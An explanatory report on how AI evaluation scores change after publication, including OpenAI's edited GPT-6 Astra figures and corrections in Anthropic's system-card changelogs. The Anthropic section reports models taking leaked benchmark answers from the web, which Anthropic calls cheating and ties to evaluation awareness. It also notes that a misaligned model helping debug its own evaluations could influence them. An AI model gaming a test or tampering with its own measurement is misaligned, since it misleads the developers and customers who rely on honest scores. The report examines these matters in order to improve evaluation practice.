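# How published AI evaluation results change after release, and how the changes can be tracked

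## What an evaluation score refers to and how it can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. GPQA Diamond, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. In other benchmarks, a model has to repair faulty software or do office work in a simulated company. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or several. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests, usually at release.

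Customers, researchers and governments rely on evaluation scores to choose a model or judge its risks, and many of these scores later change. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a large change caused by faulty grading. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, also ran a leaderboard whose grading software rejected correct mathematical answers when a model phrased or formatted them in an unexpected way. It replaced the software and evaluated all 3,751 models again, without changing the models themselves. The average score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

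### What goes into a score

Most leaderboards list a model's name, a benchmark's name and a score. The score depends on at least seven things and can change if any of them changes.

One thing an evaluation score refers to is the exact model. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. Readers cannot reliably tell from a name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names.

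Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that testers report the setting with the result. Even then, the reported setting may not be the one that applied. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes running OpenAI's gpt-oss model through several hosting companies. At one of them, low, medium and high effort all performed the same because the company never received the correct setting from the intermediary service.

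The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and sets its limits during a test. It matters most when the model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task, but how much it matters is in dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI put the effect at up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. But *Harness or Model?* (2026) cites a comparison of three open-source harnesses, by Vats and Golev, in which the same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points and only the largest difference could be distinguished from chance. That comparison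 used only 50 tasks, which makes it hard to tell a moderate effect from none.

The question set may also exist in several versions. MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, has been updated repeatedly since its release. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran the benchmark and found that Anthropic's reported results looked much more like results on version 1.0 than on version 1.2.

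The grader decides what counts as correct. It may be an answer key, software, a person or another language model. If it is a language model, the score can also depend on its version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used a language model to rate written critiques of scientific papers, and the ratings differed by 14 to 17 points between two versions of that model.

The number of attempts can change a score even more. Under a rule called pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability q of success, the model's chance of passing the question is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model with an even chance on every question would score 50% with one attempt and 87.5% with three.

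Some published numbers combine several results by a formula. For its combined measure of capability, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero, which would turn 75% on a four-option multiple-choice test into about 67%. It also uses each model's best result across effort settings and hosting companies. A simple average is also a formula, and it can miss relevant differences between models. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average failed at least one further test, such as winning on most of the tasks.

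Publishers leave out much of this information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results and checked whether each came with the few basic settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of those settings on average and the developers supplied none.

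### Five kinds of change

"The score changed" can describe five quite different events. Only some of them make the earlier number wrong.

| Change | What happens | Status of the old number |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected figure or sentence | The publisher fixes a slip in the document, such as a mistyped result or a misnamed setting | Wrong if the slip was in the number. If it was in the description, the number stands but refers to something else than readers thought |
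| Re-marking | The tester grades stored answers again under corrected rules, without running the model again | Wrong: the same answers deserved a different score |
| Re-running | The tester puts the model through the test again and replaces the earlier result | Superseded, and wrong only if the first run was faulty |
| New version of the test or formula | The maintainer changes the questions or the way of combining results | Superseded as the current figure, still correct for the old version |
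| Different model behind the same name | The provider points an alias to another snapshot | Correct for the old snapshot, but no longer a description of what the name delivers |

Several of these changes can happen to one benchmark within months. The release history of *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of whether models know current Australian clinical rules, records each change separately. In September 2026, Epstein turned nine questions into forced choices and reran every model on them. In October he added three models, which left all the earlier scores unchanged. Later that month he found that one answer key did not match the current guideline, corrected it, and re-marked the stored replies without rerunning any models.

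A tester can re-mark an answer only if somebody kept it and the question that produced it was sound. In that last repair, each model had answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the relevant rule supplied. Epstein could re-mark the unaided answers, but he now lists the others as unmeasured, presumably because the models had been given the outdated rule.

Epstein numbered the release with the corrected key 1.4.1, after 1.4. This fits the convention recommended by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which the last digit marks a bug fix. But fixing a bug can change scores, so results from two versions may not be comparable even if only the last digit differs. Other maintainers classify changes by their effect on scores. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, a clarified sentence in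 the documentation goes into a changelog (a dated list of changes) and leaves all scores comparable, whereas revised labels require a new release. The maintainers of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, issue every correction as a new release instead of editing an old one, and they accept comparisons only between scores from the same release.

When a model alias changes, an old score can appear to describe the wrong model even if the benchmark has no faults. OpenAI's model name chat-latest refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records several replacements of the snapshot behind it. A score measured under that name in June was still correct in November, but for a model that the name no longer referred to.

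### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right, and its developer publishes a score of 75%. Months later, a reader discovers that the answer key is wrong for ten questions. The model had been marked wrong on all ten, but eight of its answers are right under the corrected key. The tester re-marks the stored answers, and the score rises to 158 of 200, or 79%, although the model has not changed or been run again.

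The same repair can help another model less. If that model had 154 right, or 77%, and gains only two of the ten, it ends at 78% and the order of the two models flips. Repairs can also lower a score, because a wrong answer key gives a point to any model that makes the same mistake.

To judge whether four points is a lot, a reader needs to know how far scores on a test of this size wander by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have used. For questions with a right or wrong answer, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in a score, is

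$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. In the example this is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 200, or about 0.031: roughly 3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% interval, from 69% to 81%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the 95% interval relies.) The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20, for example, the formula gives an error of zero. Epstein uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this. For 150 out of 200, it runs from 68.6% to 80.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters in that case. Related questions cause a bigger problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions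 about each passage, Miller found that the simple method gave an error of 0.44 points, while the proper method gave 1.34.

The revision from 75% to 79% is not noise, even though 79% lies well inside the interval around 75%. The standard error of 3 points describes how much the score might have differed with other questions. Re-marking compares the same answers to the same questions under two keys, so if the new key is right, the model answered eight more questions correctly than the old key showed. Because of the standard error, though, neither score is precise enough to establish much about the model's general ability or its place relative to the rival at 78%.

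If the tester had re-run the model and the score had risen from 75% to 79%, chance could easily have explained the rise. Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same prompt and settings varied by about as much.

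### Legitimate revisions that mislead

Every step in the example was proper, but readers may be misled if the developer replaces 75% with 79% on its website without giving a date or reason. A customer who remembers the old figure may conclude that the model has improved. A journalist may compare the new 79% with the rival's old 77%, which comes from the faulty key, and report a two-point lead when the real gap is one point.

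An outsider also could not tell from the score alone what had happened. If the maintainer had deleted the ten bad questions instead of repairing them, the score would have been 150 of 190, which also rounds to 79%, but on a different test. A new model snapshot under the old name, or a lucky second run, might also have scored 79% on the unrepaired key.

Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, show how an explanation can help readers interpret a changed score. WorkBench tests whether an agent can handle office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. In 2024 its best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43% of the 690 tasks. Two years later Styles and Miller repaired the benchmark, changing the wording or the answer for 56 tasks and loosening the grading of some others. They tested GPT-4 on both versions in the same way, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57%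 on the new. They attribute the eight-point difference entirely to the fairer test. The six-point difference between the 2024 and 2026 scores on the old version must come from some difference between the two runs, probably in part the new harness. Without their note, a reader comparing 43% with 57% could mistake the fourteen-point difference for an improvement in the model.

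## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement, whose figures changed within hours

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a post on its website, which included long tables of scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and rival models from Anthropic and Google. About three hours later, several of the scores had changed, and within two days most of those had changed back. Forlini (2026) reconstructed much of the sequence for the magazine Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* by comparing timestamped copies of the post saved by a web archive.

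OpenAI planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. US Eastern time, put it up shortly afterward, and then withdrew it. The company said it could not disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores. It had earlier given Forlini two other explanations, first a software bug and then an internet outage. The archive saved five copies between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. OpenAI's account on X linked to the post at 3:32, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did so at 3:50, but many readers still got an error message. Forlini found the page loading properly about an hour later. The sixth archived copy, which Forlini dates to 5:17 in one place and 5:20 in another, has the new figures.

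The table puts Forlini's figures next to those in a copy of the post itself, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, stored on 5 September.

| Figure | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
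| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Forlini does not give a time for every change, but counts five changed metrics in the sixth copy. The table has five benchmarks, so the 5:20 column is probably right for all of them. The coding test, which Forlini does not name, must be Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scores 57.9% in the stored copy.

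### Which changes lasted

Only three of the eight figures differ between 2:23 p.m. on the first day and 5 September. Astra's coding score is 0.2 points higher, and two Anthropic models have gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. On the evening of 3 September, the post was more favorable to Astra, most of all in mathematics, where its lead over Fable 5.1 had doubled. But by 5 September, the comparison on these figures was slightly more favorable to Anthropic than the one OpenAI had originally published.

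The scores that changed back matched their original values to the decimal. If OpenAI had rerun the hallucination test, it probably would not have got both 4.2% and 12.2% again. It more likely already had two sets of results and was deciding which to publish.

OpenAI describes the "hallucination rate" as a measure of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, not of factual errors in general. Both models' rates fell in the 5:20 copy, which suggests a change in the settings or grading of the whole test rather than a lucky rerun for Astra. The change favoured Astra in relative terms, since Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times, but the gap between them shrank from 8 points to 7.4. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is how OpenAI chose which scores to report. It explains under the tables that they are "the maximum at any effort", which for a rate that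 should be low could mean either the best result or the highest number.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI built its own version from 20 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The company gave two conflicting explanations of Sol's score. It told Forlini that 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot get for Sol, which would make 5.5% the fairer figure. By 5 September it had restored 5.5%, but with a footnote calling that score "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark", a limit that customers using maximum effort would not face. By that explanation, 11.5% is the fairer figure. Perhaps the 11.5% run had both a higher effort setting and a looser limit, although OpenAI describes the settings as "similar" in the footnote. Astra scored 39% on the test, well above either figure for Sol.

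The HealthBench changes are also odd because OpenAI ran the Claude models itself. Developers usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards, as Forlini notes, in which case an edit may only mean that somebody looked up a newer entry. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, adjusted the scores for answer length, and let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. Any of these choices can move a score by a point or two. OpenAI lists them in a footnote but doesn't say which, if any, changed that afternoon.

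### The FrontierMath changes in whole problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, now in its second version because the first had many errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 43 problems, two of them public, and published scores normally cover only the 41 private ones. Each problem is worth one point or nothing.

OpenAI printed only percentages, so the counts here are this report's own calculations, which assume 41 problems. That assumption holds up well because 87.8% and 97.6% are not possible scores on 43. Fable 5.1's scores of 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Sol went from 34 to 33 and back to 34, and Astra stayed at 40 (97.6%). A score of 34 out of 41 is 82.9%, but OpenAI printed 83.0%, presumably after rounding twice. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was four problems at 2:23 p.m., eight at about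 5:20, six the next evening and four again on 5 September.

The standard error is about 5 points for 36 out of 41 and about 6.5 for 32 out of 41. Fable 5.1's score fell by 9.8 points, which is between one and a half and two standard errors. The formula is only approximate with so few problems, but the Wilson interval for 36 out of 41 runs from 74% to 95% and contains all three figures OpenAI printed for the model.

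The interval allows for a different draw of problems, but these scores presumably refer to the same 41, so it doesn't show that the fall is noise. Repeating a test on fixed problems produces as much variation as the formula gives only if the model is equally unsure of every problem, and otherwise produces less. A model that reliably solves 34 of them and is inconsistent on the rest would almost never drop to 32. A second run could have given 78% if Fable 5.1 is erratic on many of the problems, but a lower effort setting or a figure copied from the wrong row would more easily produce that score.

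One problem is worth 2.4 points, so Sol's drop from 83% to 80.5% is a difference of only one answer.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 results for one model

OpenAI had already changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 before it published the post. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, but Forlini found 99.99% in the live post. The copy from 5 September has 99.9%, so either OpenAI later edited the figure or Forlini misquoted it.

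The reason for the change from the draft is probably visible in the benchmark maker's own results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
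| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 98.6% in the draft matches the result at maximum effort, and the 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI seems to have first reported the score at the top setting, then switched to the best score at any setting, in line with the rule under its tables. The small gain may be luck. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each result comes from a single run, and the Provider Adapter scores show no clear trend across the effort levels that use reasoning. The highest of six such runs will tend to be slightly above a typical run even if effort makes no difference.

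The choice of harness matters far more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how the official harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cutting with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier material. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

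ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, models from all companies get an identical, very basic interface, and each model chooses for itself what to write down for later moves. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

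ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things: how models compare under identical conditions, and how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Both seem legitimate to measure. In July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet had accepted such general-purpose settings, provided that testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark.

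OpenAI's table compares scores from different harnesses in the same row, with Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own settings, but Sol's score comes from the official harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mismatch and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the official harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%, though Chollet gave Astra's score as 66% in a post at the time.

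### Noise, marketing or a late launch

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise of that size could explain the changes to the coding score and the HealthBench results. It does not explain why a hallucination rate would halve and then return to exactly its old value, and it is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly ten points in mathematics. OpenAI's reference to the available models fits these changes better, because it suggests that OpenAI had results from several configurations and was correcting its choice among them, as it said it was considering for Sol on ExploitBench.

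Some experts suspect "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. The archived pages don't show whether this happened. However, doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's progress look smaller, and the HealthBench edits helped a competitor, so the changes do not look like a consistent effort to promote Astra.

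Reuel and Hardy's complaint about the documentation is better supported. They found "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the hallucination rate in Astra's system card, not even the number of test items. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and it gives no count. The test in the announcement may be a different one, since it concerns claims about the model's own capabilities. The edit is hard to judge without the number of items. On 200 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be chance. On 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the same drop would need another explanation.

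Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates. Chen told Forlini that the model version, its configuration, the harness and the grading typically still change in the last days before a launch, and that scores change with them. This plausibly explains the edits up to 5:20 p.m., since hardly anyone could load the page before then. It fits the reversals on the following two days less well, because by then the post was public and the press had begun to quote it. Chen would like companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score, which would have helped here whatever the reason for the revisions.

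### What the archived copies establish

Without the archive, the only evidence in the dispute would have been OpenAI's account and the memories of a few early readers. A third party's copy is strong evidence of what a page displayed at a particular moment, and two copies with different figures prove that the page was edited between them. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate to 2% after 3:11 p.m. and no later than about 5:20, then changed it back before Forlini's article appeared at 8:12 the next evening. It changed Fable 5.1's figure back to 87.8% between the article's publication and the copy of 5 September.

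The time ranges are wide because the archive saves a page only occasionally. If OpenAI posted a figure and removed it between two saves, no archived copy would show it, so more than the eight listed figures may have changed.

Differences between editions of a page can also be mistaken for edits. A copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* stored on 10 September has the same disputed figures as the 5 September copy, but it lists Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4 instead of 87.8%, or 37 problems solved instead of 36. This may be another silent edit, but the later copy is of the Chinese-language edition, and OpenAI may have prepared the two editions from different drafts. The lower figure agrees with Epoch AI's own test of Fable 5, which The Decoder reported as 88% in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

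Copies of the page can't show why OpenAI made the edits. The 2% might have come from a new run, a re-marking of stored answers, a different effort setting, a later snapshot of Astra or a typing error, and the page would have looked the same in every case. To find out which, an outsider would need OpenAI's record of the runs, with the snapshot, settings, grader and date for each.

OpenAI could also have explained the edits on the page. Neither the 5 September copy nor the 10 September copy has a note that any score had changed. The ExploitBench footnote comes closest, but readers can't tell from it that the post had displayed 11.5% for a day.

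OpenAI handled the system card differently, opening it with a dated change log. One entry for 22 September corrects Astra's HealthBench scores, which a misconfiguration had affected. The card now lists Astra at 64.7% on HealthBench Professional, while the announcement listed it at 63.4% on both 5 and 10 September. The entry gives the date and a brief reason but not the old scores, so readers still need an earlier copy of the card to work out the size of the correction.

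## Anthropic's system cards and their lists of corrections

Anthropic also opens its system cards with a dated changelog. The entries often give the old figure next to the new one, which OpenAI did not do when it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has four such corrections, all from the month after the model's release in February 2026. Each changed a score by less than 0.25 percentage points.

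| Date | Result | Old | New | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro | 70.7% | 70.6% | Fixed a wrong figure in the text |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Found three more cases of cheating |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Re-marked three answers as wrong |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Re-ran 11 questions, of which eight stayed correct |

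The first entries, from 6 February, are mostly tidying, such as making capitals in the footnotes consistent. But Anthropic also changed every mention of the benchmark OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of that computer-use test. The score stayed at 72.7%, but anyone who had compared it with results on the original OSWorld had been comparing two different tests.

In the text of the card's first edition, Anthropic listed the previous model, Opus 4.5, at 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions that involve images. A summary table gave 70.6% for the same result, and Anthropic corrected the text to match. Anthropic doesn't name the model in the changelog, so a reader would naturally assume that the correction was to Opus 4.6's score, which was 73.9% throughout.

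### A safety commitment quoted three ways

The 10 February entry that could matter most corrects the wording of a promise rather than a number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 promised sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model could secretly undermine the people using it, for future "frontier AI models that clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The first Opus 4.6 card restated the promise as covering "all future models exceeding" those capabilities. The changelog records a correction to "all future frontier models exceeding" them, which Anthropic made to mirror the original sentence.

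The corrected sentence omits the word "clearly", so it commits Anthropic to slightly more than the company had promised in November, though to less than the first edition of the Opus 4.6 card did.

The word "frontier" could have made a practical difference within a week. On 17 February Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that it did not consider a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 has a short analysis of sabotage risk instead of a full report, on the grounds that the model was generally less capable than Opus 4.6. Under the first edition's wording, the question would have been whether Sonnet 4.6 exceeded Opus 4.5. It came close, scoring 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 80.9% and 59.8% for Opus 4.5.

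### Answers found on the web

The other three corrections concern tests the model took with web access. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers a model has to find online. On either test, the model may find a page that discusses the benchmark and take the answer from there.

Anthropic guards against looked-up answers on Humanity's Last Exam in two ways. A blocklist keeps known pages out of the model's searches. After the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads all the transcripts and flags any in which the model seems to have got an answer from a source about the exam. Staff review only the flagged transcripts and mark the confirmed cases wrong, so a case that Sonnet 4.5 misses still counts as a correct answer. In February, an improved version of the check caught three cases that the original had missed. Three answers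 out of 2,500 equal 0.12 percentage points, which is consistent with a fall from 53.1% to 53.0% after rounding.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it improved the check, but refers readers to a blog post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. The BrowseComp entries give some idea of what the check was meant to detect. Anthropic calls the flagged cases "unintended solutions", and it repaired one of the tests by extending its blocklist and rerunning the questions "with the leaks removed". The model had apparently found leaked answers on pages that a longer blocklist would have excluded. Anthropic also uses the word "cheating", but whether it fits depends on the case. A model can find a leaked answer without looking for one, although the subject of the blog post suggests that the model sometimes recognized what it had found.

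Claude models also help produce the scores. Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but considers this danger small for Opus 4.6. It also mentions the risk that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

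### The BrowseComp arithmetic

Anthropic reports the corrected BrowseComp scores to two decimal places, which is enough to work out how many answers were correct. For the single agent, the score went from

$$\frac{1063}{1266} = 83.97\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1060}{1266} = 83.73\%$$

and for the system of several agents, in which one agent divides the work among others, it went from

$$\frac{1099}{1266} = 86.81\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1096}{1266} = 86.57\%$$

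Each score fell by three answers, so the gap between them stayed at 36. But Anthropic treated the two tests differently. It marked the single agent's three flagged answers wrong without giving the model another try. In the test with several agents, it re-ran the 11 flagged questions, and the agents solved eight of them without the leaks.

Marking an answer wrong was harsher than re-running the question, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the multi-agent system would have scored 1,088 out of 1,266, or 85.9%, and its lead would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. If it had re-run the single agent's three questions, the single agent might have kept credit for one or two. Neither treatment is wrong, but some of the published lead comes from using a different one for each system.

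The corrections are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A score of 83.73% on 1,266 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, or four times the correction, so a customer choosing a model could ignore the change.

Anthropic re-verified only the highest-scoring single-agent configuration. This affects a chart in the card that compares the accuracy of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 at various limits on the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) they may use. Accuracy rises as the limit goes from 1 million to 10 million. After the correction, the best point comes from the improved check and the others from the old one. The lower points may still include leaked answers, in which case the chart slightly understates the benefit of a higher limit. Another configuration may also now be the best, if it was within three answers of the top score and had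 used no leaks.

Anthropic made the same corrections for Sonnet 4.6 on the same day, and they were larger. The single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, or from 946 correct answers to 937, which matches the nine that Anthropic re-marked. The multi-agent score fell by one answer more than Anthropic's explanation accounts for. Anthropic writes that it flagged 11 answers and that five were still correct after the re-run, so the score should have fallen by six answers, from 1,046 to 1,040, or from 82.62% to 82.15%. The corrected score is 82.07%, which is 1,039 answers. One more answer may have changed for some other reason, or Anthropic may have miscounted. The difference hardly affects the model's reputation, but readers could find it only because Anthropic had published both scores and the counts.

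### What other Claude changelogs record

The correction with the most serious implications is in the Opus 4.5 card. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. The old chart showed scores on the public test set, and the new one shows scores that the benchmark's makers reported on a semi-private set. Anthropic also corrected its statement that the model had trained only on the benchmark's public training set. The company had pooled the public training and test sets, reshuffled them and trained on part of the combined set.

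Together, these two changes mean the first chart probably showed results on some puzzles the model had seen in training. Anthropic stresses that it did not train on the semi-private set, so the replacement scores don't have this problem. The changelog doesn't list the old or new scores, though, so a reader who wants to know how much the public set raised the model's score needs the original edition.

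Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a changelog dated 8 April, the day after the card itself. Anthropic removed a quotation from a section of anecdotes about the model's behaviour because it came from Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. An outsider would find such a mistake hard to notice. Anthropic also corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report, but it doesn't say which findings changed. Finally, it renamed its version of Epoch AI's combined measure of capability so that readers would not confuse it with Epoch AI's public leaderboard.

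Other entries correct the conditions under which a score was obtained, but not the score itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has only one line, dated 3 June, which replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on multi-agent systems. Opus 4.6 had improved considerably on BrowseComp when Anthropic raised its token limit above 1 million, so an outsider who tried to reproduce a result with the original limit could easily have got a lower score and blamed the model.

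Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, has several corrections of this sort. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and on some topics the older Opus 4.8 answers in its place. Anthropic had mislabelled Fable as Mythos on charts in three sections. It had also attributed Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, to maximum effort instead of high effort. For BenchCAD, a test that involves images, it had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. The BenchCAD correction seems to give the wrong section number, 8.15.4, since the table of contents lists the test in 8.16.4.

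One correction to the Fable and Mythos card concerned alignment risk, the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend. In the first edition, Anthropic described this risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed assessment. It changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Two months later, it raised the estimate itself from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain, according to an overview of its models (Anthropic, 2026). A reader who had kept only the first edition's summary would have found "low" in both June and August and missed the increase.

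At least one entry in that changelog records a change to the system rather than a correction. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed one of Fable 5's safeguards so that an Opus model takes over when the safeguard detects an attempt to build a rival frontier model. Anthropic then updated the descriptions throughout the card. The earlier text had been accurate, but customers were now using a somewhat different system under the same name. Anthropic kept a description of the original safeguard only in the card's section on model welfare, because the findings there concerned that version.

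Anthropic's changelogs don't rank changes by importance, so readers have to go through the whole list to find what matters to them. The Opus 4.5 changelog, for example, lists fixes for a repeated "of" and a missing decimal alongside a new paragraph on whether Anthropic trains on the model's written reasoning.

### Results from the highest-scoring snapshot

Even a correct score in a system card may come from a snapshot of the model that nobody outside the company can use. The introduction to the Opus 4.6 card says that results refer to the final, publicly available snapshot unless otherwise specified. A few pages later, Anthropic adds that many of its dangerous-capability evaluations "measure whichever snapshot scored highest". These evaluations test whether a model could help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The candidates include snapshots from different points in training,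 and some are "helpful-only" versions that were not trained to refuse harmful requests.

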